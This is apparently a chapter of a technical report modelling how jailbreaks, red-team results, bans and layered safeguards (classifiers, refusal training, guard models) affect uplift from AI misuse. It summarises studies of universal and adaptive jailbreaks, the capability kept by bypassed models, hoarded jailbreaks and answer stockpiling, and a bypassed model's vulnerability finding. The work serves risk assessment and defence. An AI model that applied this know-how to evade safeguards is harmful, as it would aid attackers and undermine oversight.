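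The misses can't be quite that evenly spread, because the red-teamer's set produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the finding that random search turned up no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker than it looks. FAR.AI argues that the errors don't change the ranking of models, which seems right given the large gaps between models. The miss rate comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the final human labels contained no successes among 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

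FAR.AI also leaves out "dynamic" attacks, which repeatedly query the model and adapt to its responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much. It notes that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol excludes the attacks most likely to succeed against them.

### Success rates against Anthropic's classifiers

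Anthropic's first paper on its current type of classifier, from 2025, reported thousands of hours of red-teaming. The company added the classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. FAR.AI thinks the strongest safeguards in its 2026 test reflect more than a year of such work. A total number of hours can show that many people tried to get past the safeguards, but E(r) requires the time each person needed, which the total doesn't show.

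In a more recent test, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*) tried 28 jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests against the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing through. But one adaptive, automated attack got 92% to 100% of requests through on the three models the classifier protected (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), and the next best reached 84% on two of them. With only 25 requests, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. FAR.AI found different models robust in July, and Anthropic may have fixed this weakness by then.

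Success rates are easier than prices to convert into time per request. If each try takes m minutes and succeeds with probability s, an answer takes m/s minutes on average. In OpenAI's cyber tests, for example, the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5% between two models. At ten minutes a try, an answer would take 24 minutes on the older model and nearly two hours on the newer one. If the attackers in the worked example faced these delays, uplift would fall from 5.04 to 1.76. An almost fivefold drop in the success rate would therefore cut uplift by a factor of less than three.

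This conversion assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, an attacker may learn from refusals or lose an account because of them. The conversion also leaves out the time needed to develop the attack. For the strongest attack in Anthropic's test, each answer would take little more than one try, so nearly all of the evasion effort would go into developing the attack and replacing it after a patch.

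### Testers who never succeed

Red-team tests have a fixed budget, and some testers will not have found a way past the safeguards when it runs out. Statisticians call such results censored because the developer knows only that success would have taken longer than the test lasted.

Suppose ten testers each have 40 days to find a universal jailbreak that would work permanently. Four find one, after 5, 10, 20 and 30 days, and six don't. If the developer averages only the successes, the average time to find a jailbreak is about 16 days. Counting each failure as 40 days raises the average to 30.5 days. If the developer instead assumes that testers have the same chance of success every day, the estimated average is about 76 days, because the testers found four jailbreaks in 305 days of work.

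These choices greatly affect the result. Suppose attackers fall back on what they could do without the assistant whenever the search isn't worth their time. If the developer leaves out the six testers who failed and calculates harm separately for each of the other four, uplift in the worked example is 5.08 units. If it keeps them and assumes all six would have succeeded just after day 40, uplift is 4.02. If it assumes they would never have succeeded, uplift is 2.03. The test can't show where the true figure lies between 2.03 and 4.02, but a cautious developer could use the higher one. Dropping contractors who do badly, as the 2025 design does to keep people motivated, pushes the estimate towards 5.08, like leaving out failures.

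Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, handles such data without discarding anyone. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply it to automated red-teaming of AI agents. For each harmful goal, they try up to ten attack plans in sequence and record the number of the first plan that works. If none does, they record the number as infinite. The survival function gives the chance that the model has resisted every plan up to number s, and the discovery function is one minus that:

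Sur(s) = Pr(S > s),  Dis(s) = 1 − Sur(s)

They also sum the discovery function over all ten plans to get a single score, the "restricted mean jailbreak discovery". Suppose two models both fail on 40% of goals by the tenth plan. The score is 4.0 for a model whose failures all came at the first plan and 0.4 for one whose failures all came at the tenth. The two models would look equally robust if judged by an ordinary success rate.

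Talokar and colleagues also estimate the hazard, the chance that the next plan works when all the earlier ones have failed. They use it to separate the effect of the attacker's language from the difficulty of the goal. A developer could use the same method to separate the effect of a tester's experience from the difficulty of a request, and so roughly estimate how much longer novices would take.

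Their analysis measures time in plans, so a developer would need to measure it in hours instead. It also stops at the first success, while E(r) covers hundreds of answers. The developer could repeat the analysis for the time to the tenth answer, the fiftieth and later ones, each time treating testers who hadn't got that far as still working. Fewer testers would reach each later point, so the estimate would be least certain for the long attempts that cause most of the harm.

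### Does a bypassed model keep its ability?

Some ways of getting past safeguards make the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured it without having to judge dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology, then bypassed the refusals and checked the answers. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

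tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy after the bypass) / accuracy without refusals

The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a model loses when an attack bypasses its safeguards. It covers only the questions that the bypassed model answered, so a low success rate doesn't raise it. Across eight kinds of attack, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that succeeded equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. The tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version.

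Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a safety case for a frontier model shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. The jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The automated attack that got past the classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

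Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of one generation of models, while Zhu and colleagues compared models from different generations. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, which reduces the measured loss in performance. Their jailbreaks came mostly from experienced red-teamers, and they studied only Anthropic's models. Their study is newer and covers much more capable models, so it is probably the better guide to current ones. Both papers found that the best attacks reduce the model's performance very little.

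Attackers will prefer the attacks that reduce the model's accuracy least, so the average tax (loss of accuracy) over many attacks is the wrong figure for a safety case. But they can only choose among attacks that still work. In Anthropic's test, the model lost 10% to 14% of its accuracy under the second-strongest attack, and about a third under some of the others that got past the classifier most of the time. If a developer patches the strongest attack, the tax on the remaining attacks may rise.

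Suppose a jailbreak takes three days to find, as in one of the earlier examples, and uplift is 6.27. If the chance of a successful attack fell in proportion to the model's accuracy, a 33.1% loss of accuracy would reduce uplift to 3.47, but a 2% loss would reduce it only to 6.10. That assumption is crude. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least. In a preliminary test of the model carrying out a task as an agent, the average loss was 40%, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. A cyberattack that depends on the model doing the work might therefore lose more than a project in which a novice mostly asks questions.

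A developer that follows the 2025 design already counts the tax. The grader compares each answer with the unsafeguarded model's, so a worse answer gets a lower score and the tester has to spend more time improving it. E(r) includes that time, so reducing the success curve as well would count the same loss twice and understate the risk. FAR.AI's graders check whether an answer is relevant and specific but not whether it is accurate, so a developer using those results would have to measure the loss separately.

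## What happens when safeguards fail after release

A red team tests the safeguards in place at the time, using the attacks its members can find within their budget. After release, many more people can attack the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that some of these people will share what they find, even though they may not want to cause harm themselves. A novice can then use a universal jailbreak without the skill to discover one, so the earlier estimate of E(r) will be too high.

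SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that OpenAI red-teamed GPT-5 for about 5,000 hours before release. At least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of its release. Five thousand people trying for an hour each would match that effort, and a popular chatbot can easily attract that many. Their claims were about instructions for explosives, so they don't establish that anyone had a universal jailbreak.

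Attacks on one company's model can also work on other companies' models. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems with a single way of rewording requests.

Developers change their own safeguards too. Claude Fable 5 hands some biology questions to a less capable model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these handovers by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and the protection against dangerous ones may be as strong as before. But a red-team test from June would have measured the old safeguards.

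An old estimate can also be too high. In a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that identifies Log4Shell, a real software flaw. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. In the uplift model, p_none has risen to the level of p_pre.

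### Three policies

The hypothetical developer in the 2025 paper follows three policies to keep risk below the threshold T*:

1. Test the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release, and release it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. Keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available. Red teamers may search for months, and can pick up jailbreaks that other people post or sell.
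3. Correct a dangerous deployment within one month. If an evaluation predicts that risk will pass the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues call the month a "grace period" and say that its length is arbitrary. They expect developers to respond as fast as they can, and recommend drills before release.

The paper is inconsistent about when the month starts. In its summary, the developer acts within a month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold, but in the full safety case, it acts within a month of finding risk above the threshold. Under the second wording, risk could exceed the threshold for weeks without any breach of the policy. To avoid this, the developer forecasts the risk one month after a sudden loss of all safeguards, and that forecast must stay below T* as well.

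### Simulating a sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues forecast harm by simulating a hypothetical universal jailbreak that becomes available to everyone on a chosen day. Novices begin their attempts at random times, spread evenly over the simulated period. Each attempt follows the safeguarded time-cost curve, p_post, until the jailbreak appears. Each attacker then continues along the unsafeguarded curve, p_pre, from the point that matches their progress so far. Averaging many runs gives the expected harm on each day, expressed as a yearly rate.

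In the published run, risk levels off once the assistant has been available for many months. After the jailbreak appears, risk rises quickly, passes the threshold three months later, and then levels off again. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a grace period of one month is short enough for their example. The three-month figure depends on the values they chose, so another developer would have to run the simulation with its own inputs.

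The worked example, with p_pre(t) = 0.08(t/360)² and safeguards that stretch every project by a factor of 1.5, shows the step from one curve to the other. Suppose a novice has worked for 90 days when the jailbreak appears:

- The safeguards have held the novice to the progress of 60 unsafeguarded days, so the chance of success is p_pre(60) = 0.22%.
- After 30 more days without effective safeguards, the novice has made 90 days of progress, and the chance is p_pre(90) = 0.50%.
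- If the safeguards had held, 120 days of work would have been worth 80, and the chance would be p_pre(80) = 0.40%.

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix appears to get this step wrong. It finds the equivalent point correctly and looks up p_pre(90) = 0.50%, which already includes the novice's 0.22% from before the jailbreak. It then adds that 0.22% again and returns 0.72%. On the day of the jailbreak, the code would double the novice's chance of success from 0.22% to 0.44% before they had sent any requests after it.

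The code also has no separate case for people who start after the jailbreak, who should follow p_pre from their first day. Clymer and colleagues may have used different code for the published run. If they used this code, counting progress twice would make risk pass the threshold too early, so correcting the mistake would lengthen the three months and would not overturn their conclusion.

### How much time a developer has

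The same method gives a risk forecast for the whole worked example. Suppose the assistant has been available for at least a year, so that every attempt under way began with access to it. An attempt of length L that ends s days after the jailbreak, where s is less than L, has made as much progress as it would have made in (2L + s)/3 days without safeguards. The jailbreak therefore takes longer to have its full effect on longer attempts.

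| Days since the jailbreak | Annual rate of harm | Uplift | Uplift if twice as many people start after the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.90 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 30 | 4.68 | 2.48 | 2.76 |
| 60 | 5.36 | 3.17 | 3.45 |
| 90 | 6.11 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| 180 | 7.56 | 5.36 | 10.14 |
| 360 | 8.78 | 6.58 | 15.36 |

If T* is 5 units, uplift takes 159 days to pass it, so a month is enough time to react. If T* is 3, the developer has 53 days. If T* is 2, it has only 12, although the safeguarded assistant's uplift was 1.71, below the limit, on the day before the jailbreak. A developer that wants a month to react would have to refuse a release at T* = 2, because uplift would reach 2.48 within that month. The grace period that a developer can allow therefore depends heavily on how far below the threshold uplift starts.

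Applying the uplift model directly to the jailbreak, with E(r) near zero, gives an uplift of 6.58 immediately (equation 4), because the model calculates the long-run average. The simulation instead shows how long the actual rate of harm takes to reach that level.

Closing the jailbreak doesn't undo the progress that attackers made while it worked. If the developer restores the original safeguards after exactly 30 days, and everyone returns to the safeguarded curve from the point they have reached, the lapse adds about 0.33 units of expected harm. Only 0.03 of that falls within the 30 days. The rest comes later, when people who got ahead during the lapse finish their projects. Three such lapses a year would add about one unit to an uplift of 1.71, even if the developer met its one-month deadline every time.

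### What the simulation assumes

Clymer and colleagues list three assumptions behind the simulation, the first being that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like the same assistant without safeguards. This assumption is cautious because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse and the developer may still catch some attackers by other means.

The second assumption is that how fast an attacker's chance of success rises depends only on the current chance and the assistant available. This lets the simulation move someone halfway through a project onto the other curve. The assumption is doubtful when a few answers matter much more than the rest. A novice might spend 90 days on everything except one problem that the safeguards prevent the assistant from solving. When the jailbreak appears, the novice gets that answer and immediately catches up with someone who had an unrestricted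 assistant all along, with a 0.50% chance of success instead of 0.22%. If every attacker were in this position, uplift would jump from 1.71 to 6.58 on the first day, and there would be no grace period.

The same assumption rules out stockpiling. Someone who expects the developer to fix the jailbreak could ask months of questions in one sitting and save the answers. Suppose a novice who will work for 360 days does this on day 90. If the saved answers were as good as live help, the chance of success would be 6.7% even if the developer closed the jailbreak the next morning, compared with 3.6% had the safeguards held and 8% with no safeguards. Saved answers are probably a poor substitute for help with problems that arise along the way, but they may be enough where the difficult part is a plan or a design.

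The third assumption is that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their spacing. The last column of the table drops this assumption and doubles the number of people who start after the jailbreak appears. With T* at 3 units, the developer then has 41 days instead of 53. The difference is modest because nobody who starts after the jailbreak finishes in less than 30 days, but by day 90 the newcomers account for nearly a third of the uplift. A developer that fixes the problem within a month avoids most of this effect if the newcomers lose interest once the jailbreak stops working.

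### Harms that take days

A grace period works only while attackers still have most of their project ahead of them. If every attempt in the worked example lasted five days, and the curves were rescaled to keep annual harm the same, uplift would pass 3 units about a day and a half after the jailbreak and reach the full 6.58 on the fifth day. A developer that used its whole month would spend the remaining 25 days at maximum risk. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow for harms that happen quickly.

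Some cyberattacks are plausibly this fast. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack across about 20 computers in a corporate network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The simulated network is poorly defended, and The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether either model could beat a well-protected one. Even so, an attacker with a working jailbreak and a model that does the work itself might complete such an attack in an evening.

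Harms that take few requests cause a similar problem, even if the rest of the project is long. If someone needs only a dozen answers and can get them all at once, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon is enough, even if the developer patches its models every day. The developer would then have to rely on attackers never finding a jailbreak, which is much harder to show than that it can respond quickly.

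### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

The simulation measures time from when the jailbreak appears, but the developer can start responding only once it finds out. With T* at 3 units, uplift passes the limit after 53 days, so a developer that needs 30 days to respond has 23 days to notice the jailbreak. Continuous red-teaming helps most when someone posts the jailbreak publicly, because the testers search the same places as attackers.

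Some jailbreaks never become public. The Indian Express reports that people who find a new one sometimes hoard it so that companies won't patch it. Hoarding also limits the damage, because fewer attackers have the method. If a tenth of the novices in the worked example had a private universal jailbreak that never stopped working, uplift would be 2.19. It would exceed 3 only if more than a quarter of them had one. The worst case for a developer is a jailbreak that spreads widely among people who want to cause harm, in places that neither its red team nor its bounty programme monitors.

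The developer might also detect the misuse itself, but this is difficult when an attacker spreads a project over many requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) tested such attacks and ordinary jailbreaks on questions about biology and cybersecurity, and found that both gave attackers useful help and easily got past existing defences and detectors. Companies have begun to look for wider patterns. OpenAI describes automated systems for its GPT-5.6 models that search across conversations for unsafe behaviour that would not be clear from any single moment.

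### How fast developers respond

The best-documented case of a correction is Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

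The cut-off took hours at most. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, still had access at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time that day, when he was already quoting Anthropic's statement about the report. He ran a script that sent the model a short message every minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59. Restricting access, the extreme measure in the third policy, is therefore quick once a developer has decided on it.

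Repairing the safeguards took longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access 19 days after the suspension, on July 1. That is within the paper's one-month limit. The 19 days include talks with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time. Nobody outside the company could use the model during the repair, while the developer in the 2025 paper is allowed to keep its model available for the whole grace period.

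The case is a weak test of the response to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. By the company's account, the technique exposed nothing unique to Fable 5, so in the uplift model it would have added almost nothing to p_post. The US government prompted the response, and no risk estimate had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also says that the new classifier, introduced as the fix, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A developer that faces this trade-off repeatedly will be tempted to respond slowly to jailbreaks that look minor.

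Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale to define which jailbreaks are urgent, based on four scores. Two measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, based on how far it takes them beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. The other two measure how soon it could become a real problem, based on how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack and how easily someone could obtain it. Reviewers can raise the final level but never lower it, and one reason to raise it is that the developer has no fix available in the near term.

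These scores overlap with the inputs of the what-if simulation. The first corresponds to the gap between p_pre and p_none, and the last to how quickly a jailbreak reaches most attackers, which the simulation treats as immediate. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak already in use against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It gives no deadline for a complete fix, so an outsider can't calculate a grace period.

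OpenAI describes a similar process but doesn't say how long it takes. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it said it would continue automated red-teaming during deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. The retest matters because the period of exposure continues if a patch only seems to work.

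The institute found a universal cyber jailbreak in every round of testing GPT-5.6, which also points to a problem that a deadline for fixing each jailbreak can't solve. A developer could fix every one within days and still always have another one left to fix. Novices might rarely find one themselves, but if someone kept publishing new universal jailbreaks as fast as the developer fixed the old ones, uplift in the worked example would stay close to 6.58 units all year.

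## Models that multiply the probability of passing each barrier

The 2025 uplift model treats every safeguard as a delay, but some attackers give up for good after repeated refusals, and a developer can ban others or report them to the police. For these attackers, the probability of getting past the safeguards at all is a more useful measure than delay.

Call that chance B. Let k be the share of the AI's help that survives once an attacker is past the safeguards, since a bypassed model may give worse answers (the losses measured on the strongest models suggest a k close to 1 for the best attacks). P_pre and P_none are the chances of success with an unrestricted assistant and with none, averaged over all attempts. An attacker who fails to get past the safeguards succeeds with probability P_none, and one who gets past them succeeds with probability P_none + k(P_pre − P_none). Averaging over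 both groups and subtracting the harm without AI gives:

uplift = a × D × B × k × (P_pre − P_none)  (7)

In the worked example, a is 10, D is 100, P_pre is 0.878% and P_none is 0.219%. Uplift without safeguards is again 6.58 units (the success rates above are rounded), and uplift with safeguards is 6.58 × B × k. Uplift with safeguards can't be negative, so equation 7, unlike equation 4, needs no floor.

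### Event trees and layers of protection

Safety engineers have long calculated risk with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe in a reactor, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt event trees and other classical tools to advanced AI. They also complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities.

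Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a simpler related method that the chemical industry developed in the 1990s. It gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of risk, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' handbook *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013). If the level gauge on a fuel tank fails once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. Engineers multiply that rate by the chance that the fuel ignites to get the rate of fires.

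Engineers also use the method in reverse. The *LOPA* course run by Britain's Health and Safety Executive covers how to find any shortfall against a company's existing risk criteria. If the company tolerates one overflow in 100,000 years, the tank needs another layer that fails at most one time in ten.

In equation 7, attempts per year replace the gauge failures, the safeguards replace the alarm and the shut-off, and k(P_pre − P_none) replaces the chance of ignition. An important difference is that an attacker can try again after every failed attempt.

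### Repeated tries

Suppose refusal training lets through 10% of an attacker's tries and a classifier lets through 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of tries get past both. When a share s of tries gets through, the chance of at least one success in N tries is:

B = 1 − (1 − s)^N  (8)

Over 200 tries, the probability of getting past the safeguards at least once (B) is 63%, and uplift is 4.17 units, or 3.33 if k is 0.8. So safeguards that stop 99.5% of tries can still leave nearly two thirds of the risk the assistant adds.

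If the developer permanently bans the attacker after 20 tries, B falls to 9.5% and uplift to 0.63. Halving the classifier's pass rate instead would reduce uplift only to 2.59. But the ban's effect depends on how well identity checks stop the attacker from opening new accounts. One extra account gives the attacker 40 tries and raises uplift to 1.20, while ten accounts in total restore the original 200 tries and 4.17 units of uplift.

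Equation 8 assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Attackers who learn from refusals will do better than it predicts. If attackers differ in skill, using their average success rate overstates the risk. If half the attackers succeed on 1% of tries and the other half never succeed, the average is still 0.5%, but B over 200 tries is 43%, not the 63% that equation 8 gives for the average rate. Averaging evasion times in equation 4, by contrast, understates the risk.

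Differences in persistence matter more, because persistent attackers make more tries and are also the most dangerous once they get through. If the novices in the worked example make two tries a day for as long as they keep going, B is 26% for those who stop after 30 days, 97% for those who work for 360 days, and 48% on average. Putting the average into equation 7 gives an uplift of 3.17, but calculating each group separately gives 5.52. A developer who uses this form should apply it to each length of attempt and then add up the results.

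### When layers fail on the same requests

Companies often describe their safeguards as "defence in depth", which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* explains as having several protections so that safety is maintained if some of them fail. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates.

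If instead every request that gets past the classifier would also get past refusal training, the combined pass rate is 5%, the rate of the stronger layer alone. B over 200 tries exceeds 99.9%, and even with the ban after 20 tries it is 64%.

Most real pairs of layers presumably fall somewhere between these cases. The usual measure is the correlation φ between their failures, which is zero if they are independent. For layers with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the combined rate is:

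s = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))  (9)

With pass rates of 10% and 5%, φ can't exceed 0.69, the value when the failures overlap completely.

| φ | Tries that get through | Uplift, ban after 20 tries | Uplift, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.63 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.36 | 5.94 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 2.58 | 6.54 |
| 0.69 | 5% | 4.22 | 6.58 |

A correlation of 0.1 would look negligible in most studies, yet it more than doubles uplift in the case with the ban.

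The developer can avoid estimating φ by testing the layers in sequence. If the red team tests the classifier only on requests that got past refusal training, the classifier's pass rate will reflect any overlap. Event trees work the same way, because the probability at each branch depends on what has already happened. If the classifier lets through 5% of all harmful requests but 30% of those that got past refusal training, the combined rate is 3%, and uplift with the ban is 3.00.

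Industrial engineers have the same problem. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of the British regulator HSE, warned that significant dependent failure violates the independence assumptions of layer of protection analysis (LOPA). HSE guidance recommends diverse technology, physical separation, and independent utilities and maintenance. The closest equivalent for AI safeguards is to combine layers that work in different ways.

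There is some evidence that layers of different kinds fail more independently than layers of the same kind. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%. When Yang paired them with a judge, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

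Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. On a strict count of misses, two judges count as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge combined with the rules counts as about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. If the refusal training and classifier in the example counted as 1.3 layers, 3.2% of tries would get through and uplift with the ban would be 3.14. At 1.9 layers, uplift would be 0.81. The safeguards in the 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues are probably more like the pair of judges, because the developer trains the assistant and the classifiers on the same jailbreaks.

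Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than showing that they are independent. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt to the layers. On another team's data, the rules paired with a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Every layer missed most cases in that data, and a layer that catches almost nothing adds little protection even if it is independent. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a domain that they didn't cover.

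### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that adapts in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. Their seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, included filters on the text of requests, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model that classifies requests and answers. An automated attack tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, first against each safeguard separately and then against several combined. The researchers repeated this three times.

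Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. Six of the seven safeguards made little difference, with success rates between 65% and 75%, but the guard model cut the rate to 3%.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that safeguards failed on overlapping requests in all fifteen pairs it could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. A revised version fixes a flaw that could make attacks on different safeguards repeat the same search. Correlations among the six weak safeguards now run from 0.49 to 0.65, but two separate attacks on the model with no safeguards also correlate at 0.62. The overlap is therefore little evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounts for 71% of the average correlation.

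That doesn't make the product rule valid. If some requests can easily get past every layer, the layers fail together on those requests, and B depends on how much the failures overlap, whatever the cause.

The six weak safeguards together also let through more requests than multiplication predicts, 57% rather than about 14%. The success rate of attacks on each safeguard already reflects the bare model's own resistance, so multiplying the six rates counts that resistance six times. Alotaibi and colleagues use a better estimate, the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked separately, but at 47% it was still too low. Five of the six combinations they attacked were weak enough for a meaningful comparison, and all five let through more than this method predicted. The six safeguards on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, also let through more than estimated, 6.3% rather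 than 1.3%.

All seven safeguards together also rejected 83% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the bare model. Results from testing each safeguard separately would have predicted 60%, the share of harmless requests that at least one safeguard rejected on its own.

Alotaibi and colleagues studied only single-message attacks, on two small open models with one set of harmful requests. An automated grader judged most of the answers, and the only person who checked a sample was a co-author. They acknowledge that their method works poorly on strong safeguards, because a correlation is nearly meaningless for a layer that almost never fails. This limits the method's use to a frontier developer, whose case for release depends on such layers.

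### Working backwards from a threshold

Equation 7 can turn a risk threshold, T*, into a target for the safeguards. If T* is 1 unit, B × k must stay below 1/6.58, so B must be below about 15% when k is 1. In the example, independent layers with a ban after 20 tries give a B of 9.5%, which meets the target. With a correlation of 0.1 between the layers, B is 21%, which misses the target.

Equation 8 turns that into a target for the red team. If attackers get 200 tries each, no more than about one try in 1,200 may get through. To show this with 95% confidence, the red team would need about 3,600 tries without a success. If the ban reliably stops attackers after 20 tries, the limit rises to about one in 120, and 365 failed tries would be enough. Both test sizes assume that the red team's tries resemble those of real attackers.

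The target also depends on the expert inputs. With thirty attempts a year instead of ten, B has to stay below 5%, and with a hundred, below 1.5%. Even chemical engineers, who have failure data for pumps and valves, can get misleading results. If they choose a cautious value for every layer, the LOPA may show a large gap that doesn't exist, and the company then spends money closing it for little or no reduction in risk.

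### Why one success rate isn't B

A published attack-success rate is usually the share of requests or tries that got through in a test, whereas B is the chance that a person gets through over a whole project. For example, 8.5% of requests got through in OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra. If B were 8.5%, uplift in the worked example would be 0.56. If 8.5% is instead the chance per try and attackers get 20 tries, B is 83% and uplift is 5.47. The older model's rate of 41% gives an uplift of 6.58 over 20 tries, so the newer model would reduce uplift by only 17%.

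The developer also has to decide what counts as passing the barrier. If one success yields a universal jailbreak that keeps working, a single success in 200 tries is enough. But if each success yields only one answer and the attacker needs three, the attacker must succeed at least three times. At 0.5% per try, the chance of that in 200 tries is 8%, and uplift falls from 4.17 to 0.53.

B also depends on the attacker's method. In the study by Alotaibi and colleagues, the guard model let through 3% of attacks by one automated method and 19% by another, although the second method tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. A developer who had tested only the first method would have underestimated the second's success rate by a factor of about six.

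### Lost time and lost attackers

| | Time form (equation 4) | Probability form (equation 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | a, D and how long each attempt lasts | a, D and how many tries each attacker gets |
| Help from the AI | Two curves of success against time | Two average success rates, and k |
| Safeguards | Time to get r answers, and requests per day | Pass rate of the assembled safeguards |
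| Effect on the attacker | Gets through late | Gets through or doesn't |
| Requirement if T* is 1 unit | At least 0.33 days of evasion per answer | B below about 15% |

The probability form does not account for delay. If every attacker eventually gets past the safeguards but needs 30 days to do it, B is 100% and uplift is the full 6.58 units, whereas Equation 4 gave 3.92 for the same delay.

The time form does not capture deterrence. Suppose each try takes ten minutes and 0.5% of tries get through. An attacker then needs 200 tries on average, or about four working days. This delay hardly matters over a project of several months, and equation 4 gives an uplift of about 6.15. But if a permanent ban stops everyone after 20 tries, fewer than one attacker in ten gets through, and uplift is 0.63. A developer who relied on the time form alone would in that case overstate the risk almost tenfold.

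The probability form is probably better where bans are hard to evade or an attacker needs only a handful of answers. The time form suits long projects in which attackers can keep returning. A developer can also combine them, using B for the people whom the safeguards stop for good and the time-cost curve for everyone else. B must then leave out failed tries that the red team has already counted as lost time, or the calculation will count the same obstacle twice.

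In the earlier example of ten testers searching for a jailbreak, B is 40% if the six who failed would never have succeeded, and equation 7 gives an uplift of 2.63. Subtracting the days that the four successful testers spent searching lowers the uplift to 2.03, the value calculated in that example.

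## Scenario models and expert forecasts of misuse risk

Equation 7 takes the number of attempts, the damage and the two success rates as given. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a method for estimating those inputs. It tried the method on cybercrime, where industry surveys and law-enforcement reports give experts something to start from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, sets out six steps:

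1. Choose scenarios that together represent the domain, each with its own type of attacker, target and attack.
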